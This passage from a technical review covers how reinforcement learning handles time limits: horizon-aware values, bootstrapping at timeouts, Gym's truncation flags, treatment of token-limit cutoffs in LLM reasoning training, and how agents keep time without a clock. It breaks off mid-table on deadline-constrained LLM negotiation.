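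$$C^*(s,a,g,h) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} C^*(s',a',g,h-1)\Big].$$

The earlier table for the Queue of Cars lists exactly such probabilities, with the exit as the goal.

The agent takes the action with the highest $C^*$ for its current horizon h, then reduces h by one after each action. The horizon is therefore a deadline, which a person can choose when giving the agent its goal. Training doesn't require episodes of every length because the code assigns a goal and a horizon to each transition after storing it.

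Naderian and colleagues used a simulated frozen lake, a 7 × 5 grid with two holes, to show the effect of h. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The shortest route to the goal takes six moves and runs past the holes, while a longer route goes around them.

With h = 6, the agent took the direct route, which leaves no steps to spare. If that route is a straight line, every move must go as intended, which happens with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. No other route could reach the goal in time. With h = 24, the agent took the detour, which Naderian and colleagues say lets an agent reach the goal almost certainly. Two comparison methods gave the policy no horizon, and each learned a single route.

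The published routes show the most likely path, not measured success rates at each horizon. Naderian and colleagues admit that training did not always produce the safe route for large h, perhaps because the agent explored the direct route more often. The experiment shows that one trained agent can hold both policies, but it does not show how reliably training produces them.

They also argue that $C^*$ tolerates larger errors than ordinary Q-values. Suppose a goal is five moves away and a wrong first move adds two more. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the two actions are worth 0.951 and 0.932, so errors of about 0.01 could reverse their order. At h = 5, $C^*$ is 1 for the right move and 0 for the wrong one. But this advantage depends on a tight horizon. At h = 7 or more, both actions have a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

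When no deadline is given, Naderian and colleagues let the agent choose the horizon from its current state. It picks the smallest horizon h whose chance of success is at least a set fraction, such as 90%, of the best achievable. The agent repeats this choice at every step, so although its value function is horizon-aware, its policy depends only on the state and the goal and does not track remaining time.

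They proposed this version for comparisons with methods that lack a horizon. In one test, the agent had to drive a car with a limited turning angle around walls. C-learning reached 86% of the goals, in 16.5 steps on average when it succeeded. A version of deep Q-learning that also learns from goals it reached by accident reached 51%, in 20.1 steps. A third method, which learns by imitating its own past successes, reached 80% but took 32.6 steps. The third method's developers had also considered giving the policy a horizon, but dropped the idea because they saw no practical benefit.

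Naderian and colleagues also tried giving the agent a variable discount factor instead of a number of steps. Success in the car task fell to 30%, and to 2% on the hardest goals. This doesn't compare discounting with deadlines fairly, because they drew the discount factors uniformly between 0 and 1. Half were below 0.5, where a reward 20 steps away is discounted to almost nothing, which made much of the training useless for distant goals.

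The table includes the time-aware PPO of Pardo and colleagues for comparison.

| Method | Does the critic or value function receive the horizon? | Does the policy receive it? | Type of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware PPO | Yes | Yes | Deadline |
| Horizon-aware value function with TRPO | Yes | No | Deadline |
| Finite-horizon advantage weights | No, it only sets the weights | No | Deadline |
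| Fixed-horizon Q-learning, acting on the longest horizon | Yes | Only as a constant, H | Receding |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Yes, in separate explanatory functions | No | Receding |
| C-learning with a countdown | Yes | Yes | Deadline |
| C-learning with a horizon chosen from the state | Yes | Only as a function of state and goal | Neither, as it is chosen afresh at each step |

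## Estimating value beyond the timeout

If a robot should keep hopping for hours, its task is time-unlimited, and the agent's value estimates should include the reward it would have earned after the cutoff. Training episodes never contain that reward, so the agent has to estimate it. Giving the agent the remaining time as an input is the wrong fix here because the time limit is not part of the task.

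### The rule at a timeout

Pardo and colleagues split the unlimited value at the time limit. One part is the reward that the agent collects before the episode stops, and the other is the value of the state in which it stops:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\,v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\,\big]$$

The episode supplies the first part and the critic has to supply the second. Partial-episode bootstrapping does this with the one-step target

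$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at an environmental termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout.} \end{cases}$$

Code that treats a timeout like a fall uses a different target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{whenever the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two rules disagree only on the last step of an episode that reaches the time limit. In code, the difference is a single word:

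```
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value         # wrong at a timeout
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value   # right
```

`done` equals 1 whenever an episode ends, so the first line removes the value of the next state even at a timeout. `terminated` equals 1 only when a fall or another event in the task ends the episode. The Farama Foundation's guide to time limits lists the first line as a common error and the second as its correction.

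For a Hopper that balances on the spot with γ = 0.99, the correct rule gives V = 1 + 0.99V at every step, including the last. Solving this gives the true unlimited value of 100, whereas the incorrect rule gives about 91 with a 1000-step limit. Bootstrapping at timeouts also removes the state aliasing, because the value that the agent is trying to learn for each posture no longer depends on the time left.

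PPO needs only a small change to estimate value beyond the timeout. Pardo and colleagues removed the wrapper that reported time limits as terminations. Unless the robot had fallen, they used the critic's value for the last state when computing advantages.

### Long routes from three-step episodes

Pardo and colleagues reran the Two-Goal Gridworld, with its three-step episodes, and changed only what Q-learning did at a timeout. The value at distance d from the larger goal now follows

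$$v(d) = -1 + 0.99\,v(d-1), \qquad v(1) = 49,$$

which gives 49, 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6 for distances 1 to 4. Each extra move lowers the value by only about 1.5.

The agent learned to head for the larger goal from every cell, which is the best policy without a time limit. In a cell one move from the smaller goal and six from the larger, the smaller goal is worth 19 and the larger 41.7, so the agent should head for the larger one. By the same formula, the larger goal would still be the better choice if it were 23 moves away. When Q-learning treats timeouts as endings, it estimates the larger goal's value at only 3.6 from the original six-move distance.

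No training episode covers a six-move route. The agent estimates the route's value by combining what it learns from separate episodes, some starting near the goal and others farther away. It therefore learns to pursue a reward beyond the end of the current episode, which is relevant to what goals such training can produce.

### Hopper, Walker2d and the cube

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with γ = 0.99 on the robots Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of at most 300 steps, then tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts clearly outperformed standard PPO on both robots. They also trained standard PPO with the usual 1000-step limit for comparison and concluded that short episodes are enough if the agent bootstraps.

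The published curves are weaker evidence of endurance than the million-step test suggests, because they show the discounted sum of rewards. For a steady reward, a discount factor of 0.99 puts 95% of the weight on the first 300 steps, so an agent that falls at step 2000 would score almost the same as one that never falls. The stronger evidence is a separate statement that a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

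In the third task, Infinite Cube Pusher, a ball pushes a cube from target to target endlessly, earning a reward of 1 for each target reached. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on 50-step episodes and tested them on 1000-step ones. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO, although the paper again shows the results only as a plot.

The gap is probably large because the agent gets no reward for bringing the cube closer, and an episode can stop with the cube just short of the target. Such an episode contains no reward, so standard PPO learns that the approach was worthless. An agent that bootstraps credits the approach once its critic has learned that a cube near its target is valuable.

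Second, the agent has time to reach about one target in 50 steps. If it can reach a target every 50 steps and γ = 0.99, its value just after reaching one is about 1.5 without a time limit, but only about 0.6 if the return is cut off 50 steps later. An agent that learns from the shorter return has little reason to position the ball well for the target after next.

### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

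Experience replay makes the error last longer, because timeouts from earlier policies stay in the replay buffer, the agent's store of past transitions. Zhang and Sutton had reported in 2017 that a large replay buffer can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their tests, a gridworld with a fixed start, a fixed goal, a penalty of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning with initial values of 0 and chose a random action 10% of the time. (The text of the paper describes the task as undiscounted, while a caption gives γ = 0.99.)

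Averaged over 30 random seeds, results again worsened quickly as the buffer grew. Bootstrapping at timeouts made the agent learn much faster, and the size of the buffer then made almost no difference.

With a penalty of −1 per step and no discounting, a cell 40 moves from the goal has a value of −40. If an episode times out there and the code treats the timeout as an ending, it counts no further penalties and sets the target to −1, the same target as for stepping onto the goal. The agent is therefore wrongly trained to treat running out of time as success.

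Suppose one in ten stored moves from that cell towards the goal coincides with a timeout. The average target is then 0.9 × (−1 − 39) + 0.1 × (−1) = −36.1. The cell appears almost four moves closer to the goal than it is, so a detour through it can look worthwhile.

As the agent improves, it reaches the goal sooner and stops timing out in such places. A small replay buffer soon discards the old timeouts, but a large one keeps them in the training data. With bootstrapping, an old timeout is an ordinary record of one move, its reward and the next cell, and it stays accurate however the policy changes.

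*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a further complication in training legged robots with soft actor-critic, which also uses a replay buffer. PPO discards its data after each update, so it can compute the value at a timeout once and use it immediately. If soft actor-critic stored that value, the value would go out of date, because the critic keeps changing and the algorithm needs the value of actions that the current policy would choose, not those of an earlier policy.

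They therefore store the state itself and recompute its value whenever the transition comes up. By default, their simulator returned only the state after the reset, in which the robot is already back in a starting position. They changed it to return the state before the reset as well. Each stored step also has a flag d for any ending and a flag b for a timeout, and the next value enters the target with weight

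$$m = b + 1 - d.$$

This weight is 1 on an ordinary step (b = 0, d = 0) or at a timeout (b = 1, d = 1), and 0 after a fall (b = 0, d = 1).

With this and other changes, soft actor-critic matched or exceeded PPO's rewards on seven legged robots, though it needed more computing time. The other changes included tighter action limits, a less erratic initial policy and targets that span several steps. Sabatini and colleagues did not test the timeout handling separately, so the result doesn't show how much that change contributed.

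### The critic must know the last state

Bootstrapping at a timeout replaces the missing reward with a prediction, which Pardo and colleagues note has to be reliable. The prediction is most likely to be wrong for a state that the agent reaches only at the cutoff, because no recorded step begins there and so no target corrects its estimate. A table would leave the value at its initial setting, and a neural network would extrapolate from other states. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to every state before it.

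This problem is mostly absent in Hopper because the gait repeats. When an episode stops at step 300, the hopper has usually been in the same posture many times before, with hundreds of steps of reward still to come. The problem doesn't arise in the gridworld because episodes start in random cells, so every cell is sometimes visited with all three steps left.

Estimating value beyond the timeout is harder when the task changes as it goes on. For example, a robot might always start at the same point on a track with a ditch 350 steps ahead. If every episode stops at step 300, the agent never reaches the ditch, and its critic will predict that the ground stays flat. Bootstrapping can't correct this because the ditch never appears in the data. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore what lies past the cutoff, which here would mean starting some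 episodes close to the ditch.

If the critic is reliable, the designer can also end episodes for reasons other than a time limit. Some training schemes start the agent near the goal and then gradually farther away. In that case, Pardo and colleagues suggest ending an episode once the agent reaches a region it already knows well and using the critic's value estimate for the rest of the route.

### Termination and truncation in software

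Gym marked timeouts even before version 0.26, but in a place that was easy to miss. Its step function returned four items, including the flag `done` and a dictionary of extra information, in which the entry `TimeLimit.truncated` marked timeouts.

Many programmers didn't know about this entry. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on deep Q-learning, and only the one from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled timeouts correctly. That library avoids the flag because its environments return a discount factor that the learning code can multiply by the next value.

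From version 0.26, the step function returns five items, including separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags. The developers deliberately broke existing programs with this change. They had considered a special version of `done` that also recorded why the episode ended, but old code would have kept running with the same error and no warning. They also rejected Google's approach, partly for the same reason and partly because they wanted the library to describe tasks without prescribing how an agent should learn.

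The `truncated` flag covers both time limits and cases where a robot leaves the permitted area, if the boundary is a physical restriction of the set-up and not part of the task. A learning algorithm should bootstrap in these cases too, though the critic's value estimates may be unreliable outside the area.

### When the correction makes a difference

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) found no benefit from handling timeouts correctly. The study compared over 50 design choices in PPO and similar algorithms by training more than 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant, all with a limit of 1000 steps.

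The study sampled many combinations of discount factor, learning rate, timeout handling and number of frames between decisions. The best results with and without correct timeout handling showed no apparent difference. The study suggests that the time limit was probably long enough for incorrect handling not to matter, and advises that large step limits need no special treatment.

The one-state task gives some support to this explanation. Treating timeouts as endings there amounts to lowering the discount factor, and a shorter limit lowers it further. The table starts from γ = 0.99:

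| Time limit | Estimated value (correct: 100) | Equivalent discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 91.0 | 0.989 |
| 300 | 75.2 | 0.987 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 0.970 |

With 1000-step episodes, the agent becomes slightly more short-sighted, which would rarely change its choices. With 50-step episodes, as in Infinite Cube Pusher, it looks only about a third as far ahead.

However, *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of simulated walking tasks affects learning, found significant improvements from bootstrapping at the same 1000-step limit. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the other robots.

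Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained thousands of simulated ANYmal robots at once, using PPO with γ = 0.99. Episodes lasted 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, which also makes 1000 steps. The robots could learn to walk without bootstrapping at timeouts, but adding it raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's errors on its training targets.

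In this training set-up, each robot contributed only 24 steps to a typical update, so an episode spanned about 40 updates and some robots could time out during almost any of them. Rudin and colleagues found that other implementations often avoided the problem by assuming that tasks never time out, or do so only at the end of a batch of data. The team had to modify Gym's interface to detect the timeouts. *Surgical Gym* (2023), a simulator for training surgical robots, later adopted the same correction.

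The length of the limit therefore can't explain the null result by itself, but the length of training might explain part of it. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps and averaged its score over the whole run, including the early period when most robots fall long before the limit. The standard training run of Rudin and colleagues took 1500 updates of about 98,000 steps each, or nearly 150 million steps, so most episodes could have ended in timeouts for much of the run.

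HalfCheetah doesn't fit this explanation, because its episodes end only at the time limit. It showed a clear gain in one study and none in the other. The studies also used different implementations and measures of success, and no experiment seems to have shown which difference matters.

The correction should matter most when many episodes reach the limit and the limit is short compared with how far ahead the agent needs to look. It also matters when timeouts cluster in particular states. If the error lowers every value by the same proportion, the ranking of actions may not change. But if a fast gait occurs only late in an episode, the error makes it look worse than the slow steps that lead up to it. Replay adds to the risk, and so do step penalties, because a timeout then appears to end the penalties.

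### Longer rollouts instead of a critic

An untrained critic cannot supply a useful value at the cutoff. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* addresses this case by first training an actor to imitate an expert, then running that actor and training a new critic on the resulting returns. If the runs stop at an artificial limit and rewards are positive, the critic starts with values that are too low.

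The remedy is to let the runs continue past the nominal limit T until discounting makes the missing reward negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value and the designer accepts an error of at most τ, the runs should last

$$T^{\text{ext}} = \left\lceil T + \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil$$

steps. The reward missing from the return at step T is then at most $\gamma^{T^{\text{ext}}-T}\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which the formula keeps below τ. Returns from earlier steps have even smaller errors. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and τ = 1, a 1000-step run has to last 1459 steps. At γ = 0.999 and the same τ, it would need almost 7000 extra steps.

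Across 15 simulated tasks, the longer runs reduced the total steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. This approach uses extra simulation instead of an assumption about the critic, and it works only if the task can continue past the limit.

### Time-outs misread as failures

The same error can distort the evaluation of a policy after training. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that handle objects and keep trying until they succeed or an operator stops them. The evaluator has only recordings of these attempts and a signal that marks success. This signal is the same for a robot that timed out just before placing an object and one that could never have placed it. Estimates that count both as failures undervalue the policy, which Wang and colleagues call truncation bias.

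The method uses a scale on which −1 means that the robot has reached the goal and values near 1 mean that success is far away or never observed. A state k steps before success gets a value of $1-2\gamma^k$. The method first computes these values from the successful recordings alone, then searches the timed-out recordings for states that also occur in successful ones. Each such state gets the value that the successful recording implies, and this value then passes back to the states before it.

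For example, a robot might drop a block, pick it up again and time out while carrying it to the box. If other recordings show the robot carrying a block and then succeeding, the method counts the recovery as progress. An attempt counts as a complete failure only if it neither reaches the goal nor overlaps with an attempt that does.

In two simulated tasks and one with recordings of people folding cloth, the method tracked progress better than Monte Carlo estimates and one-step temporal-difference learning. Real recordings never contain exactly the same state twice, so a neural network has to determine which states are similar enough to share a value. If a robot usually gets stuck in some position but once escaped from it, the correction may overrate that position because it relies on the one success.

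### Answers cut off at a token limit

A similar problem arises when language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Each answer is an episode, and each token, a short piece of text, is a step. Training code cuts off answers that reach a maximum number of tokens. The reward usually depends on the final result, so an answer cut off mid-argument has no result to score.

Many of these systems cannot bootstrap because they have no critic. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without a value estimate for an unfinished answer, the designer has to penalize it or leave it out of the loss.

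*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two ways to treat answers cut off at the length limit. The baseline gave them a punitive reward, which can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving them out of the loss, a practice called overlong filtering, raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30 to 36 points.

DAPO then added a gradual penalty. It is zero for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty raised the score from 38 to 41, after another change had raised it from 36 to 38. The changes were added one after another, so their individual gains might differ in another order.

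Overlong filtering discards the steps before the cutoff, whereas bootstrapping still lets the agent learn from them. Filtering also removes any penalty for running out of tokens, so a model can learn to write longer and longer answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) observed this in models that write code. Filtering more of the cut-off answers made answers grow longer faster and reduced their variety. Performance also reached its first peak earlier, but less filtering led to a higher peak.

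Penalties also hinder learning when the limit is tight. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a limit of about 8000 tokens initially cut off about 40% of answers. In *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason briefly, an answer over the limit earned zero. Early in training, all 16 answers to about half of the questions earned zero, mostly because they were too long. The advantages for such a question are all zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Training then favours easy questions the model can already answer within the limit.

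Later tests suggest that the best treatment of cut-off answers depends on the token limit. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of techniques for training reasoning models, found that filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, it mainly removed unproductive answers. Many of the answers cut off at that length had become repetitive and would probably never have finished, so penalizing them would have been reasonable.

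*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the limit in stages from 8000 to 32,000 tokens. Filtering worked better in the earlier stages, but in the last one the model did better with penalties:

| Test, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens | Filtering | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

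The differences are small. According to the report on the model, the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score is 0.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap on that test could be due to chance, although results were better with the penalty on all four tests.

One possible explanation is the distinction between time-limited and time-unlimited tasks. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens, so a training limit of 8,000 was only a convenience, and an answer that exceeded it might still have succeeded in the test. In the last stage the training limit matched the test limit, so an answer that ran out of tokens in training would also have failed the test. The limit had then become part of the task, which would make the penalty appropriate. But the model trained with penalties also kept a small lead when the tests allowed 64,000 tokens (73.0 to 72.4 on AIME 2024), so the matching limits may not be the whole reason.

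## How agents keep time without being given a clock

A time-unaware agent receives no explicit measure of time, but it may still be able to infer how far into an episode it is. Other parts of its input can change steadily over the episode, and an agent with a memory can count steps. Researchers therefore have to check how well an agent could infer the time before drawing conclusions from its behavior under a hidden time limit.

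### Cues in the observation

Pardo and colleagues give several reasons why time-unaware agents often do well. Two of them, rare timeouts and strong discounting, make it harmless not to know the time but don't help the agent infer it. The others, such as an observation that tracks the distance travelled or states that occur only at one stage of an episode, can reveal the time. In the Queue of Cars, for example, a car one slot from the exit has already advanced eight times, so at least eight steps have passed.

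Such cues can be too imprecise to act on. Suppose that Hopper's observation included its horizontal position and that the robot hopped at 2 metres per second. It would cover 1.6 centimetres per step, so a position of 15.84 metres would indicate step 990 of 1000. But if its average speed varied by 2% either way between episodes, it could reach that position as early as step 971 or fail to reach it before the timeout. The agent could tell that the end was near, but not precisely enough to time a dive that takes 20 steps. The relationship between position and time also changes with the gait, so a critic that infers time from position has to keep relearning it as the robot gets faster.

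### Memory as a clock

Pardo and colleagues add that a memory of past observations may partly make up for a missing clock. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. If the code resets this state at the start of every episode, the network can in principle count the steps since the reset. When the time limit is fixed, this count determines the time left.

Many agents instead receive a stack of their last few observations, which contains much less information about elapsed time. Four snapshots of a Hopper balancing on the spot look the same at step 400 as at step 999. The stack reveals the time only in the first few steps, before it is full. A longer memory reveals more. Zhang and An point out that during idle periods, the time stamps in their robot policy's memory advanced and images in which nothing happened took up slots. Deleting the time stamps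 would still have left those images as a sign of elapsed time.

### Reproducing an interval

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) studied whether agents without a clock can learn to measure time. They adapted a task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent views a simulated screen and acts by making small eye movements. It starts a trial by fixing its gaze on a central cross, and a target appears elsewhere on the screen. A red "Ready" cue flashes, and after a sample interval a yellow "Set" cue follows. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze onto the target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the sample interval. The sample intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

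The study compared two agents that differed in one component. The first had an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 units. The second had a feedforward layer of the same size and no memory, so it chose each eye movement from the current image alone.

The recurrent agent reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It also succeeded with intervals it had not been trained on, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorizing ten durations.

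The memoryless agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, and for the shortest and longest intervals they were biased towards the average interval. It also did less well on new intervals. The spread of its waits grew with the length of the interval, much as it does in people and other animals.

Deverett and colleagues then examined how the recurrent agent kept time by tracking the combination of LSTM units that accounted for the most variation in activity. This signal rose from the Ready cue to the Set cue, then fell, returning to its starting level after an equal amount of time. A longer sample interval produced a higher peak and a longer descent. The LSTM in effect counted up and then back down, while the agent kept its gaze near the centre during the sample interval.

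The memoryless agent moved its gaze along a fixed path as soon as the Ready cue appeared. When the Set cue came, it turned onto a second path to the target. Where it turned depended on how long the sample had lasted, so its gaze position stored the elapsed time, and the network could read that position from the next image. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", from stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in the environment. They compare the agent's behavior with that of rats that learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements.

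An agent without memory can therefore keep time if its actions affect what it observes later. A Hopper agent could let one joint angle drift slowly over the episode and use the angle to tell the time. Pardo and colleagues' time-unaware agents apparently didn't learn to do this, since they never learned the final jump. A drifting joint might also make a hopping robot slower or less stable, whereas the agents in Deverett and colleagues' task could move their gaze freely.

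Two variations show how easily recurrent agents learn to keep time. Deverett and colleagues gave one agent an LSTM with fixed random weights, and it learned the task as well as the original. The state of a random recurrent network already changes over time in ways that later layers can learn to read. They also computed the policy and value updates on chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, making the chunks shorter than nearly all the intervals. This severely impaired the memoryless agent but not the recurrent one.

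### A clock that oscillates

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of clock, which developed in an agent with an LSTM trained to watch a video frame by frame and mark every fourth frame. The agent received a reward of 1 for each correct mark and −1 for each wrong or missed one. Each episode lasted 20 frames, enough for five marks.

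The LSTM's activity oscillated instead of counting up and down. The strongest pattern repeated every four frames and accounted for 56% of the variation. The units that most influenced the decision to mark a frame also had some of the largest swings, and they peaked on the frames that earned a reward. In a version where a red frame signalled the start of the task, strong oscillations at this frequency appeared only after the signal. These results suggest that the agent used the oscillation to choose its actions, but Pednekar and colleagues did not disrupt the rhythm to see whether the marks shifted with it.

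The trained agent still kept time when the images changed. It scored the maximum of 5.00 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames, so it wasn't relying on landmarks in the training video. But agents trained from the beginning on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn the task in the same amount of training. The agent apparently needed coherent images to learn to keep time, but not to do so afterwards.

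These tests measured transfer to new images, not to new durations. Pednekar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each interval of two, three, four or five frames.

### Timing across different scales

Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) tested durations in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*. They built a recurrent memory called CogRNN and calculated its weights in advance from a model of animal memory. After an event such as a flash, the units in its first layer decay at different fixed rates. The second layer combines these signals so that each of its units peaks at a particular delay after the event.

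The delays increase by a constant ratio from one unit to the next, and each unit's active period widens in proportion to its delay. The row of units therefore represents the logarithm of elapsed time. Because

$$\log(at) = \log a + \log t,$$

stretching every duration by a factor a shifts the pattern of activity along the row without changing its shape. A task with long intervals should then be no harder to learn than the same task with short ones.

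Kabir and colleagues compared CogRNN and LSTM agents on four tasks that required judging durations or remembering a stimulus, and varied the time scale up to tenfold. In one task, the intervals ranged from 30–48 steps at the shortest scale to 300–480 at the longest. CogRNN agents learned at about the same speed at every scale. The learning speed of LSTM agents depended on the scale, and they failed to learn a version with realistic three-dimensional images.

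A fifth task resembled Deverett and colleagues' interval reproduction task. Kabir and colleagues trained the agents on intervals of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 steps, and also tested them on the intervals halfway between. The table gives the mean accuracy across intervals after 100,000 trials.

| Memory | Trained intervals | New intervals |
|---|---|---|
| CogRNN | 85% | 76% |
| LSTM | 29% | 21% |

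CogRNN's timing transferred well to most of the new intervals, but at 15 steps its accuracy was only 20%. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their LSTM agents might have learned all the intervals with much more training. Their LSTM results are therefore more about how fast an LSTM learns than what it can eventually do, and they don't contradict the near-perfect timing in the earlier study.

For the hardest test of transfer, they added layers that detect the pattern of activity anywhere along the row. They trained this agent at one speed, then slowed the whole task by factors of two and four. It performed perfectly without further training, while agents with a simple recurrent network failed. The advantage holds only for durations within the range the memory's designer chose.

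### Absent, recoverable, represented or used

Claims that an agent "knows" the time can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Status of the time | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing that the agent receives or remembers varies with the time | No method can predict the time from the agent's observations and memory |
| Recoverable | A calculation on the agent's present and past observations would give the time | A separate program predicts the time from those observations |
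| Represented | The network's internal activity varies with the time | A simple decoder predicts the time from that activity |
| Used | The agent's choice of action depends on the time | Its actions change when an experimenter alters only its time signal |

A network may never keep track of time, even when it has the information to do so. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a language model could in theory use the number of tokens it has written to estimate how long it has been writing, but only if it had some awareness of its own speed. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that simple decoders could estimate from a model's internal activity how far it was through its reasoning, although less well when the reasoning was long. Neither result shows that a model acts on the information.

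Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found good reasons not to assume that an agent uses information about time just because its units encode it. They trained recurrent agents either to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer or to remember a stimulus during a delay and then choose the other one. The second task required no timing. Agents trained on either task had units that were active at particular moments, which neuroscientists call time cells. Nearly all units in untrained networks also met the criterion for time cells.

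In the duration task, a decoder could read the elapsed time as accurately on trials that the agent got wrong as on those it got right, so a failure to track time doesn't explain the agent's mistakes. Lin and colleagues also set groups of units to zero, and removing time cells harmed performance no more than removing random units. Information about time was spread across the network and mixed with its other computations. When they let the agent move around during the delay, location was the only variable that its units significantly encoded in its own right, although many units still appeared tuned to time.

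In networks with separate pathways for the policy and the value, units whose activity rose or fell steadily with time were common in the value pathway and almost absent from the policy pathway, where activity oscillated instead. Few of these networks learned the task, so the evidence is limited, but it is consistent with the fact that learning discounted values involves predicting how far away a reward is. A decoder that finds the time in an actor-critic agent may be detecting information that only the critic uses.

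*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents use information about elapsed time, and did so under a real time limit. The agent had to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, but could see only the part in front of it. Episodes lasted at most 32 steps, and the reward for success at step t was 1 − 0.9t/32, so later success earned less. An LSTM agent did far better than memoryless ones, which looked like evidence that it remembered what it had seen.

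Most of the advantage disappeared once the memoryless agents received the step count:

| Agent | Step count in input? | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 95.0% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | No | 67.0% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | Yes | 91.5% |
| Memoryless network of the same size | No | 65.1% |
| Memoryless network of the same size | Yes | 91.7% |

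A linear decoder could also predict the step count from the trained LSTM's state, explaining 84% of the variation in the count. It could predict nothing useful from the observation alone. The figure for the LSTM's state was already 52% before any training, so only part of this time information came from training.

The LSTM's memory therefore held a recoverable step count, and a clock could replace most of what memory contributed. It is less certain that the original LSTM used its internal clock to choose actions. The agents with erased states were trained separately, without memory from the start, so the comparison shows how much a clock helps during learning. A direct test would be to shift the trained LSTM's internal clock and see how its actions change.

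It is also unclear why the clock helped so much. Reveron-Fonseca suggests that it made the critic's values more accurate. But the actor also received the clock and could have used it to search better, for example by turning around in the first few steps and walking later. The results come from small networks on one task, and the comparisons with and without the step count were added to the original plan.

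### Negotiating against the clock

Many language models fail to act on the remaining time even when they could work it out. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and the models knew this rule. In one condition they were told the time limit only at the start, while in the other they also saw the remaining time at every turn.

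With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, pairs reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the initial time limit and in 32% when they saw the remaining time. They were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns instead. They could also have estimated the time from the word count, as an average negotiation ran to about 630 words, which takes about 250 seconds at 150 words per minute.

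Showing the remaining time also repeats that there is a deadline. To control for this, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the original limit at every turn without giving the time left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Limit repeated every turn | Remaining time every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
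| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |

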